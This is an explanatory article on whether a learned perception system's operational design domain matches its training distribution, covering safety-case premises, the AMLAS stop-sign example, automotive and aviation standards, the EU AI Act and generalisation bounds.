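# Does the operational design domain match the training distribution? An assumption in safety arguments for learned perception

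## What are an operational design domain, a training distribution and a safety argument?

Learned perception is the part of an automated system in which a machine-learning model, usually a deep neural network, turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a car, for example, the network marks the pedestrians, lane edges and other vehicles in camera images. Engineers fit the network to a large collection of recorded examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and nobody can tell by inspecting the fitted network where it will work.

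Before a system like this carries passengers on a public road, its developers have to argue that it is safe there, using two descriptions of the world. The operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions that the developers built the system for. The training distribution is the probability distribution that engineers assume produced the training examples. In many safety arguments, developers infer that the system is safe in certain conditions because the training data cover them. That inference is sound only if the ODD and the training distribution match, but they are different kinds of thing, so even defining a match takes some care.

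An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A city runs a small driverless shuttle bus through its centre. A neural network, the pedestrian detector, draws a box around every person in the image from the shuttle's forward-facing camera. The developers say the shuttle drives by day and by night, in dry weather and in rain.

### Conditions on paper and conditions on the street

The car industry takes its definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system, or a feature of it, "is specifically designed to function" (quoted in Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, 2024). The conditions can concern weather, geography,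 time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

An operational design domain (ODD) belongs to a particular driving automation feature. Under ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, one vehicle may have several features, each with its own ODD, such as one for traffic jams on motorways and another for parking. An ODD can be narrow. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

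ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) covers how to write the statement. It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environment (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Developers may specify these in detail, for example by allowing only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, by allowing 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain, or by allowing heavy rain for up to two minutes. A broad condition includes all the standard's narrower conditions under it, whether or not the developer mentions them, so if the shuttle's developers write only "rain", they include cloudbursts.

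Hawkins warns in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems, that a condition left out of the ODD may also be overlooked in the rest of the assurance process, because teams use the ODD to plan tests and to judge the coverage of their datasets. For instance, if a system's cameras work poorly in bright sun at an oblique angle, the ODD has to describe lighting in detail.

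Even a vehicle with a carefully written ODD can meet conditions outside it. ISO uses a separate term, target operational domain (TOD), for the conditions at the place where the vehicle is to run, whether or not the ODD lists them. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025), which announces a method for checking driving datasets, gives the example of a self-driving system that is not designed for snow but is intended to run in London, where it occasionally snows. Snow is then outside the ODD but inside the TOD. When it snows, the vehicle has to recognise that it has left its ODD and bring itself to a safe state. The Warwick method therefore checks whether the datasets contain snow, although the ODD excludes it.

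Either the ODD or the TOD can be larger, depending on the case, and ISO is slightly inconsistent about which to expect. In one passage it describes the TOD as often larger, but a few lines later it says the ODD can generally be expected to include everything in the TOD. The second statement reads more like a requirement for developers than an observation about streets, and ISO acknowledges in the same clause that no practical ODD will cover every occurrence in a TOD. Connected Automated Driving's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an online taxonomy, uses the terms even more loosely. It lists "target operational domain" as a synonym for the ODD, which removes the distinction that the London example depends on.

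### Learning from a sample

The shuttle's detector is built by supervised training. People label many street images by drawing the correct boxes. The network produces its own boxes, using adjustable numbers called parameters that start out more or less arbitrary. A formula called the loss function measures how far these boxes are from the correct ones, and an algorithm changes the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. After many passes over the data, the network's boxes mostly match the labels.

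Matching the labels on the training images is weak evidence that a network will do well on new ones, because a large network can memorise the images it was trained on. Developers therefore divide their labelled data into three sets. They fit the network's parameters on the training set, compare versions of the network and choose settings on the validation set, and keep the test set back until the end. The error rate on the test set is their estimate of how the network will do on new images.

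That estimate assumes that the images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that one image carries no information about which others will turn up, and identically distributed means that every image comes from the same probability distribution. Rolls of a single die meet both conditions. If the images in the data sets do too, and the images in later use come from the same distribution, then the average error on a large test set will be close to the average error in use. Abrecht and colleagues stress that the distribution must also stay fixed between recording and driving.

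Street images usually come from video, and neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture, so they are not independent samples. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test partly measures memory and the score is too high. This is called leakage. In Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes, each city belongs to only one set, so that no street can appear in both. Developers can also cause leakage, because each time they look at the test score and adjust the network, some information about the test set gets into the design.

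The distribution also changes over time, as seasons change, sensors age and new kinds of object appear. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets because nobody foresaw them when the data was recorded. A detector trained on such data would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

A team may also deliberately train on a distribution that differs from the street. In ordinary training, every example counts equally towards the loss, whereas safety engineers calculate risk as exposure (how often something happens) times severity (how bad it is). Wheelchair users are rarer in street images than people on foot, but missing one is no less serious. The team may therefore add extra images of wheelchair users, which produces what Abrecht and colleagues call an "adjusted exposure". A test set built the same way no longer measures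 the average error on the street, though it can reveal more about the rare cases.

### Semantic level and sensor level

The shuttle's ODD is a set that specifies only which conditions are included, such as a rainy night, and which are excluded, such as a snowstorm. The training distribution assigns probabilities to images paired with their labels. Neither determines the other. Two identical shuttles with the same ODD, one in Bergen and one in Seville, would encounter rain at very different rates, and a single condition such as "rainy night" is compatible with an enormous number of images. The claim that the ODD and the training distribution match is therefore meaningless until somebody specifies the level at which they are compared and what counts as agreement.

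Including frequencies in the ODD is one way to bring it closer to the training distribution. Hawkins cites a proposal by Koopman and Fratrik that an ODD should also describe the expected distribution of rare elements that are still in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. The J3016 definition does not require this.

In the Bosch paper, Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two levels at which a distribution can be described. Their "ODD distribution" is at the semantic level, where people name properties of the world such as weather, road features and traffic participants. It covers how often each combination of these properties occurs, for instance rain together with darkness and a crowded pavement. Their "sensor data distribution" is at the sensor level, the only level at which the network receives data. It covers the concrete inputs, such as pixels for a camera or points for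 a laser scanner, together with the correct labels. Each kind of sensor has its own sensor data distribution, even when all the sensors on a vehicle share one ODD distribution.

Elementary probability theory ties the levels together. Write w for a combination of conditions, x for an image and y for its labels. Then

P(x, y) = Σ_w P(w) · P(x, y | w).

The factor P(w) is the frequency of the conditions, and P(x, y | w) is the probability of an image and its labels under those conditions. Either can change without the other. A wet autumn raises P(w) for the rainy combinations without changing the range of images that a given kind of rain produces. A new camera, or a different way of normalising pixel values, changes P(x, y | w) in all weathers without making any entry in the ODD false. Abrecht and colleagues call both kinds of difference between development data and operation "domain mismatch".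 Their examples at the semantic level are objects or conditions missing from the data because the recordings come from another region. At the sensor level, their examples are recordings from other sensor types and synthetic images that do not represent the target domain.

The formula is an idealization, because nobody can write out w in full. According to the Bosch paper, it is practically impossible to determine every relevant property of the world. For example, "rain at night" doesn't specify how many drops are on the lens, how the asphalt reflects the headlights, or whether the pedestrians carry umbrellas. The paper recommends using the ODD to guide data collection, and recording in many real situations so that the data include details that no one specified. A test track or a simulator provides fewer such details.

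The developers' images are only a sample from the training distribution, which is an idealisation of a recording campaign with particular routes, hours, cameras and rules for which images to keep. The developers can inspect that campaign. The operational distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the shuttle will receive in use, is harder to study because nobody can sample it until the shuttle or a very similar vehicle has driven those streets.

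A match between the operational and training distributions could mean inclusion, where any kind of input that can occur in operation could also have occurred in training. It could also mean closeness, where the two distributions differ little by some stated measure of distance.

### The parts of a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured set of claims, assumptions and evidence meant to show that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. The argument and its evidence form a safety case, which regulators are starting to require for driverless vehicles. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for such systems on 24 June 2026. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes it as following a safety-case approach. According to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving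 Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, the manufacturer has to show through claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver within a defined ODD, and an authority or designated assessor reviews the result. The binding version is still in a six-month objection period, and the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July (United Nations notification, 2026).

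For the shuttle, the main claim might be that the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough that the vehicle does not endanger them. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the rest of the argument supports it. The context specifies the detector version, the camera and the ODD to which the claim applies, here city-centre streets by day and night, in dry weather and rain. The developers would probably break the claim into smaller ones for dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights. They would support each with evidence, such as the number of labelled images from those conditions, the error rate on the test set, and logs from drives with a safety operator on board.

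An assumption is a claim that a safety argument relies on without proving. The shuttle's safety argument relies on the assumption that the lens is clean. It also relies on the assumption that the test images come from the same distribution as the images captured in service. Without this second assumption, the error rate measured on the test images can't be used to estimate the error rate in service.

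Context and assumptions look alike in a written safety argument, but a reviewer has to treat them differently. The developers choose the context, and they may choose badly, for example by leaving out snow in a city where it snows. An assumption is about the world, so unlike a choice it can be false, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If a reviewer doubts an assumption, the developers can turn it into a claim and look for evidence, such as by comparing test images with recordings from the shuttle's route. That comparison also assumes that the weeks of recording resemble the months of service that follow.

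## Where does the assumption enter a safety argument, and what do standards ask about it?

The shuttle's developers want to draw a conclusion about streets from a score on stored images. Written out, their argument has four premises.

1. The detector meets its performance target on the test data.
2. The test data and the training data come from the same distribution.
3. That distribution covers the ODD.
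4. The ODD covers what the shuttle meets in operation.

From these they conclude that the detector meets its target in operation.

Test results usually give developers plenty of evidence for premise 1. Premise 2 is also fairly easy to support, because developers make the test set themselves, often by setting aside a random share of one image collection. For premise 3 they tend to have partial evidence, such as counts of images that show rain. They often have no evidence for premise 4. They state the ODD as the context of the argument, or they write down as an assumption that the shuttle will stay inside it.

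The argument can fail if "covers" means only that the data include every condition. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians on dry days and 20% on rainy nights, and must miss no more than 3% overall. If 5% of the pedestrians in the test set appear on rainy nights and the rest on dry days, the detector misses 1.95% of them and passes. In a wet month, 40% of the pedestrians on the street might appear on rainy nights, and the detector would then miss 8.6%. All four premises are still true, because the data contained both conditions, but the conclusion is false.

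The developers can close this gap by showing that each condition is about as frequent in the data as on the street, or by setting a separate target for each condition, which makes the frequencies irrelevant. With a separate limit of 3%, the detector would fail on rainy nights. Separate targets do not account for differences within a condition, though. For example, the rainy nights in the data may be milder than those on the route.

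A test score estimates a network's error only on the distribution that the test images came from. The training data help explain why the network does well or badly, but they are not used to calculate the score. If the developers drew their test images at random from the shuttle's actual service, they could skip premise 3, because the score would estimate the error in service directly. But they cannot do this before launch, and they would need enough images to include rare events, so most arguments rely on the ODD instead.

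### AMLAS and a detector for stop signs

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case alongside the learned component. It has six stages, from scoping to deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides an argument pattern for each stage, a diagram of claims with blanks for the details of a particular system. The diagrams use Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, context, assumptions and evidence, so a reader can see how the argument treats each premise.

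Their running example is a stop-sign detector for a car on UK roads. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, uses the same detector to illustrate a car-industry specification. Hawkins is an author of both publications, so neither independently supports the other, but the BSI version gives more detail about the data.

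The top claim in the AMLAS argument is that the detector satisfies its safety requirements "in the defined environment". The argument includes a description of that environment, typically an ODD for a vehicle, as context. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a complete description is hard to write for open-world settings such as public roads. They suggest that developers may need a separate "confidence argument" to justify the description, but they omit that argument from the diagram to keep it readable. The only assumption they state at this level is that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. Premise 4 therefore enters the argument as context, and any support for it lies outside the pattern.

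The car's safety analysis sets three requirements for detecting stop signs. The detector must find a sign on the car's path in 95% of frames once it is within 80 metres. It must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The engineers translate these requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its bounding boxes fit the signs.

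The 0.90 must also hold over a list of conditions. Rain, fog and glare angle each have four levels, while ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to the sign each have three. Read strictly, this requirement sets a separate target for each condition, so it no longer matters how often it rains.

The engineers then write five requirements for the data. The table lists the claim in each requirement and the support that the developers in the example offer for it.

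| Requirement | What it claims | Support in the example |
|---|---|---|
| DR1 (relevance) | The images sufficiently represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera took them, with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| DR2 (relevance) | All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, and the team removes signs that do not apply in the UK |
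| DR3 (accuracy) | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The labellers receive training, and the team checks a random sample of boxes |
| DR4 (balance) | Each type of sign has the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and uses fewer of the many speed-limit signs |
| DR5 (completeness) | The samples represent each viable combination of the listed conditions | The team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones |

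The case that the data match operation rests mainly on DR1 and DR2, and both have little support. Hawkins notes that the images should also reflect where the camera sits on the car, but his evidence for DR1 covers only performance and resolution. Removing the inapplicable signs makes DR2 true as worded, but it does not add signs that exist only in Britain, and the remaining images still have German roadsides and right-hand traffic in the background. These backgrounds may not affect a sign detector much. A test on images from UK roads would show whether they do, but neither publication reports one.

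Speed limit signs far outnumber wildlife warnings on real roads, so when the team balances the data to meet DR4, it deliberately makes the training distribution differ from the operational one, as the extra images of wheelchair users did for the shuttle. The team can then no longer claim that the two distributions are close, and the argument depends on the detector reaching 0.90 in each condition.

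That makes DR5 the critical requirement, and it is very demanding. The listed conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Paterson and colleagues say completeness concerns the presence of the listed features for all classes of sign, and the German collection has 43 classes. That makes 74,304 pairings of a class with a combination, while the whole collection holds about 52,000 images. Some combinations are not viable, so the true number of pairings is lower, but many would still have few real images or none. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to ensure when there are many combinations.

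According to Hawkins, the team fills the gaps with artificial images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. It checks random samples of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. This is a sensible way to train a more robust detector, but it provides weaker evidence about operation. Because the team has few real images of heavy rain, it needs synthetic ones but has little to compare them with.

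The example's data requirements don't explicitly require conditions to be as frequent in the data as on UK roads. The phrase "sufficiently representative" in DR1 could include frequency, but the team supports it only with facts about the camera.

The example tests premise 2 in two ways. During development, the team sets aside 20% of the images in each class, which keeps the internal test images close to the training images. For the final verification, people outside the development team assemble a separate set with extra images at the extremes of the listed conditions and combinations that challenge human drivers, such as fog with an obscured sign in low light. This set differs from the training distribution by design, and it has so many hard cases that its average score does not estimate average performance on UK roads.

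The team tests fog separately, adding more and more artificial haze to the images until the detector's score drops below 0.90. Hawkins reports that the chosen model stays above that threshold up to a haze strength of 0.5 on the test's own scale. According to Paterson and colleagues, if 0.5 is more than the vehicle would meet in normal operation, the developers may argue that the robustness requirement holds. That condition is where premise 4 enters the argument. Checking it requires comparing a haze strength of 0.5 with actual fog on UK roads, and neither publication describes such a comparison.

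AMLAS first treats premise 4 as an assumption in the deployment stage. The developers keep a deployment assumptions log, which records the input distribution the model is likely to meet and their strategies for detecting when the model is outside its safe scope. The argument then claims that a process running throughout the system's life will manage any violation acceptably. Writing the assumption down helps, because engineers can then monitor it, but the argument now relies less on evidence from before launch and more on monitoring afterwards. The open questions that Paterson and colleagues list include how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds and how to monitor whether the verification evidence remains valid in service.

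Other teams have applied the method, including Borg and colleagues, who used it for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. Paterson and colleagues report that Borg's team stressed the importance of context, safety requirements and repeated revision. In SMIRK, a simulator supplied both the images and the operating domain. Premises 3 and 4 come close to being true by construction, because a condition that the simulator cannot produce is not part of the domain. The team can also sample its test data from operation, since operation is itself a simulation. SMIRK is therefore a good demonstration of how to complete a safety case. To apply the conclusion to a street, a developer would need one more premise, that the simulated images resemble what a real camera records there.

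### A template that works backwards from crashes

A detection score is of little use for judging danger unless somebody connects it to crashes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a template for making that connection. Its top claim is that the probability of an error by the perception component leading to a crash stays below a chosen bound.

The template divides the bound among hazards. In one of its examples, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the detector fails to see an approaching vehicle within 20 metres in enough frames, the car may start its turn and cause a collision. For each such hazard the developers multiply three probabilities:

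- how often the driving scenario occurs
- how often the detector makes a hazardous series of errors in that scenario
- how often those errors end in a crash.

Salay and colleagues then split the error rate according to conditions that affect perception but not the driving task. Let S be the scenario, M a hazardous series of errors, and c_j a condition such as rain or low sun. Then

P(M | S) = Σ_j P(M | S, c_j) · P(c_j | S).

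This has the same form as the formula that linked the semantic and sensor levels in the previous section. Tests of the detector help estimate P(M | S, c_j), the error rate in each condition. The frequency of each condition, P(c_j | S), can come from other sources. Salay and colleagues suggest weather bureaus for rain and vehicle sales statistics for car colours and shapes, and note that the frequencies may vary by location.

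Suppose, as an invented example, that the hazardous errors occur in 1 of every 1,000 left turns in rain and 1 of every 100,000 in dry weather. If it rains during 10% of the turns, the overall rate is 10.9 errors per 100,000 turns. If it rains during 30% of them, the rate is 30.7, nearly three times as high. A developer who moves the same car from Seville to Bergen can calculate the new rate by changing the rain frequency. With only a single average score, the developer would have to collect a new test set, or might not notice the change.

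The template also uses a different source of test data. Salay and colleagues define the test set for each scenario and condition as a sample of the frames that occur while the automated system drives a vehicle in its ODD, so test frames for left turns in rain would come from actual left turns in rain. This definition does not rely on premise 3 or mention the training distribution.

The difficulty is to obtain such a sample. Salay and colleagues provide a formula for sampling error, with m as the measured error rate and N as the number of frames. For 99% confidence, the developers use

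m + 2.58 · √(m(1 − m)/N)

as their upper bound. A measured rate of 1% in 10,000 frames gives a bound of about 1.26%. The formula treats the frames as independent, however, and 10,000 frames from a few dozen recorded turns contain far less information than 10,000 frames from separate turns. Salay and colleagues do discuss dependence between frames at another step of the argument. Errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, but a car with an awkwardly reflective surface will cause the same error in every frame.

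The bound also assumes that the sample is representative. Salay and colleagues leave that to a separate argument about the component itself, which their template does not cover, and refer readers to earlier work. That work includes a pattern by Picardi, who also co-wrote the AMLAS paper. A developer who followed the reference would probably write something like DR1, with its "sufficiently representative" images. The template shows where the assumption belongs and how much depends on it, but does not supply evidence for it.

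The template reserves part of the bound for hazards that nobody has listed. To estimate this remaining risk, Salay and colleagues suggest using a list of pre-crash scenarios from the US road safety agency NHTSA. The list accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and the other 0.6% could be a basis for the estimate. This is one of the few attempts to put a number on premise 4. They caution that the list includes only reported crashes and that data about human drivers may not carry over to automated ones. The second caveat seems especially serious for perception, because a detector can fail to see things that human drivers rarely miss, and the resulting crashes would be rare or absent in the historical record.

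### What the car industry's standards require

Hawkins illustrates ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. ISO issued it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that companies can choose whether to adopt unless a law or contract requires it.

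In the specification, "input space" means what the AI system may receive, and developers have to define it in enough detail to begin the safety work. Hawkins divides his definition into a semantic part and a syntactic part. The semantic part is an ODD, which he structures according to ISO's standard on writing ODDs. The syntactic part gives the format and relevant characteristics of the sensor data, such as image size and resolution.

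The division resembles the one between the semantic and sensor levels, but a syntactic definition contains much less than a sensor data distribution. It specifies which files the detector can accept, but not which images are likely or how rain looks through a given lens. Two cameras with the same resolution could both satisfy it and still produce noticeably different pictures of the same wet street.

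For datasets, Hawkins lists requirements about process. Developers have to:

- identify the properties of the data that matter for safety
- analyse the datasets for insufficiencies that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement
- specify countermeasures
- trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement.

None of these standards sets a minimum number of images or a maximum distance between two distributions. Developers choose those values and have to defend them. A fixed number would hardly suit both a parking aid and a robotaxi, but without one, assessors have no common threshold to apply.

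Two further requirements bear on the reconstructed argument. Test cases must adequately verify the safety requirements "within the specified input space". If the AI system meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the developers must report this to the people responsible for the whole vehicle. When premise 3 fails, the vehicle's designers can use this report to narrow the ODD or add another sensor.

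Both requirements take the specified input space as the reference. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, deals more directly with whether that space contains what the system will encounter on the road. It covers hazards that arise without a fault, when a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting the system's use. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, for example from long test drives or randomised simulations.

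Checking the data against the ODD cannot reveal such scenarios. With electric scooters, a team would have found nothing missing from the data, because the ODD did not list them either. ISO 21448 therefore addresses premise 4 more directly than the dataset requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 do. Both documents are voluntary in themselves.

### Two domains in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines two domains in Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions under which the whole system should work. The ODD is the corresponding set for the "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the model. An aviation OD is therefore roughly what a car maker calls an ODD, while an aviation ODD describes something closer to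 the training data.

EASA introduced the second domain because a description of the whole system is not detailed enough for choosing data. The OD might specify weather and altitude, and the ODD can add sensor properties, such as the brightness and contrast of the camera image or the blur from vibration. This turns some of what the car-industry example leaves to its syntactic definition into a list of parameters with ranges, which developers can use to guide data collection.

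A range in the ODD may be narrower than the matching range in the OD. Developers might limit the constituent to better weather than the aircraft can handle, so that the model is used only where it performs well enough. In exceptional cases the ODD range may be wider, because training on a wider range can improve the model. EASA also suggests that developers could stop refining the ODD once the model meets certain performance requirements.

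Developers can therefore legitimately make premise 3 true by shrinking the ODD until the data cover it. But this makes premise 4 harder to satisfy, because the aircraft still flies in every condition that they remove from the ODD but leave in the OD. The model isn't claimed to work in those conditions, so a pilot or another instrument has to take over. A reviewer needs to see both domains side by side to find these conditions. Objective DA-03 helps by having developers trace the parameters of the ODD to those of the OD where they correspond.

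Several EASA objectives connect the ODD with the data. Under DA-04, developers set requirements for the data, including completeness and representativeness. Under DM-01 they collect data in accordance with the ODD, and under DM-07 they verify that the data meet the requirements. Unlike the five data requirements in the AMLAS example, EASA's guidance explicitly treats frequency as a separate property. It describes representative data as independently sampled from the input space "uniformly (according to the right distribution)". The words in brackets suggest that EASA means the distribution in operation, although "uniformly" is an awkward choice, since uniform sampling would give hail as much weight as clear sky. EASA acknowledges that it is hard to get reliable information about how often things occur in the ODD, and that checking completeness usually needs extensive expert judgement.

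Objective DM-08 then requires developers to review the result and confirm that both the ODD and the datasets are appropriate. EASA expects them to check that they have identified the input space correctly, reassess the ODD, and verify that the test data cover all of it with the necessary completeness and representativeness. Of the requirements described so far, this one comes closest to directly demanding premise 3. It also makes developers partly re-examine premise 4, because they have to question the ODD itself as well as the data. Developers still propose what counts as "necessary", and EASA has to accept it.

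Under LM-16, developers confirm that they have finished verifying the trained model. One of the expected activities is an evaluation of its performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". If developers apply this to the levels of the six AMLAS conditions, they have 183 pairs of levels to cover, compared with 1,728 full combinations. That is achievable, since one image with a known level for every condition covers 15 pairs. But a test set could contain every pair and still lack the case that Hawkins's experts singled out, fog with an obscured sign in low light, because that case involves three conditions.

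Objective LM-04 asks for a generalisation bound, which is a guarantee about how far the error in operation can differ from the error in development. EASA writes it in the form

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ,

where E_in is the error on the training data, E_out is the expected error in operation, ε is the tolerated difference, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The guarantee looks like evidence for the conclusion of the four-premise argument. However, it presupposes that the training data are a sample from the input space that the system will meet, so it cannot also serve as evidence for the match. EASA adds that for large neural networks the bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime it points to bounds that developers can calculate from a large test set.

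EASA also says that a function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another, even though the list of ODD parameters will probably stay the same. The developers have to revise the parameters' ranges, collect data that covers the differences, and repeat the checks on the data and the model. The equivalent for cars would be to reopen the safety argument for the move from Seville to Bergen.

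EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. In June 2026 the agency released a successor to Issue 2, which, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, extends the work to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems with more autonomy.

### Drafts and binding law

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, so the specifications may still change. AVweb also reported that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

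A joint working group of the European organisation EUROCAE and SAE International has been writing the aviation industry's own standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The group was still writing it when EASA issued the second version of its concept paper, and EASA expected to refine its guidance on data requirements as the work advanced. Regulators can accept such a standard as a way to meet their requirements, but it isn't law in itself.

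Article 10 of the AI Act comes close to making premise 3 a legal duty. It requires a high-risk system's training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take into account the particular geographical and functional setting in which the system will operate. Such a rule would give an obvious reason to question the use of images from Germany for a car in Britain.

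Article 10 applies only indirectly to vehicles and aircraft. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act's full requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to some products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as toys and medical devices. For motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail, the Act instead relies on each sector's legislation to incorporate the AI requirements. EASA's proposal is one step in that process, because it responds to the part of the Act that contains Article 10. The shuttle is a motor vehicle, so Article 10 places no direct duty on its developers.

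Even where Article 10 applies directly, the duties for safety components in products start only on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that the full set of standards, which companies will mainly use to show compliance, was not expected before late 2026. Until the standards are ready, "sufficiently representative" has no agreed technical meaning under the Act.

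## Why must the operational domain lie inside or near the training distribution?

Laws and standards call for data that represent operation, but leave developers to decide how closely. Probability theory gives more specific conditions for applying an error rate from one distribution to another, and shows how wrong the rate can be when those conditions hold only approximately. The conditions correspond to the two meanings of a match, inclusion and closeness. A detector may work well even where neither holds, but its developers then need some other reason to expect that it will.

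### One detector, two error rates

An error rate is an average, so it depends on which inputs go into it. Let f be the detector, x an input and y the correct label. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is 1 when the detector gets x wrong and 0 when it gets x right. The expected error of f under a distribution D is

R_D(f) = Σ D(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of input and label. Each possible mistake counts in proportion to how often D produces it.

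A different mix of inputs alone can change the measured accuracy, as the rainy nights in the previous section showed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes two testers who measure accuracies of 94% and 86% for the same cat-and-dog classifier, because one uses mostly pictures of cats and the other mostly pictures of dogs. Either could have calculated the expected accuracy in Germany, 90.7%, by weighting the accuracies for cats and for dogs by the country's actual ratio of the two animals.

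In a safety argument, D should be the operational distribution. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a network's generalisation error this way, weighting inputs by their probability in the operational profile. They point out that this error equals the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure in the functional safety standard IEC 61508. A safety engineer can use it in a risk calculation, but an average over some other distribution is a different quantity, even if the developers measured it perfectly.

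The table uses new invented figures for the earlier shuttle example. The shares are of pedestrians, and the miss rate is the proportion of them that the detector fails to find.

| Condition | Share in the test data | Share in operation | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 85% | 60% | 0.1% |
| Dry night | 10% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Wet day | 4% | 15% | 1% |
| Wet night | 1% | 5% | 6% |

Weighting each condition's miss rate by its share gives an overall miss rate of 0.235% on the test data and 0.61% in operation. The detector's miss rate within each condition is the same in both cases, but it misses pedestrians 2.6 times as often in operation because the mix of conditions is different.

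The vocabulary of machine learning can hide the difference between test data and deployment conditions. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) describes the field's classical assumption that training and test data are drawn from the same distribution, "implying that the model is deployed under the same ...". But if developers randomly split their own images into training and test sets, both sets come from the same distribution whatever the deployment conditions are.

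### What a large test set guarantees

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version of the generalisation bounds in EASA's guidance. It applies to a detector that the developers finished before they drew the test images. Let P be the distribution of the test images, R̂ the error rate on n of them, and ε a tolerance. If the images are independent, then

Pr(|R_P(f) − R̂| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies the inequality to an aircraft taxiing at an airport. A neural network looks for No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system warns the crew if the aircraft approaches a restricted area. The safety objective allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. If misses were independent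 from image to image, the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet the objective. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% in testing and uses half the difference, 1.2 percentage points, as the tolerance. To keep the chance of a larger deviation below 1 in 1,000, the developers need at least 26,393 independent images "drawn from a representative distribution".

The calculation doesn't depend on what that distribution is. Developers would need the same number of images, 26,393, for a sunny airport as for a foggy one, and images from one would provide no guarantee for the other. Collecting more images reduces the sampling error but doesn't change which distribution the score describes. If the shuttle's developers tested on a billion pedestrians in the table's proportions, they would know the 0.235% figure to several decimal places, but the operational rate would still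 be 0.61%.

A change in the per-image error can also have a disproportionate effect on the system. In Pai's model, a miss rate of 10% per image makes the system overlook a sign in about 1 of 20,000 taxi operations. If conditions at another airport raised the miss rate to 20%, it would overlook a sign in about 1 of 250, nearly 80 times as often. Pai warns that the miss rate may change if the inputs drift, and recommends that developers state how long they expect the input distribution to stay stable. The model treats the 12 images as independent, although consecutive pictures of the same sign aren't. Pai therefore uses it to set the requirements and says that developers must not use it to verify them.

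The simple inequality does not apply to the training images, because the developers chose the network's parameters to fit them. Bounds based on training error have to allow for every other function the network could have learned from the data. A large network could have learned so many that the guarantee becomes very loose, which is the difficulty EASA acknowledged.

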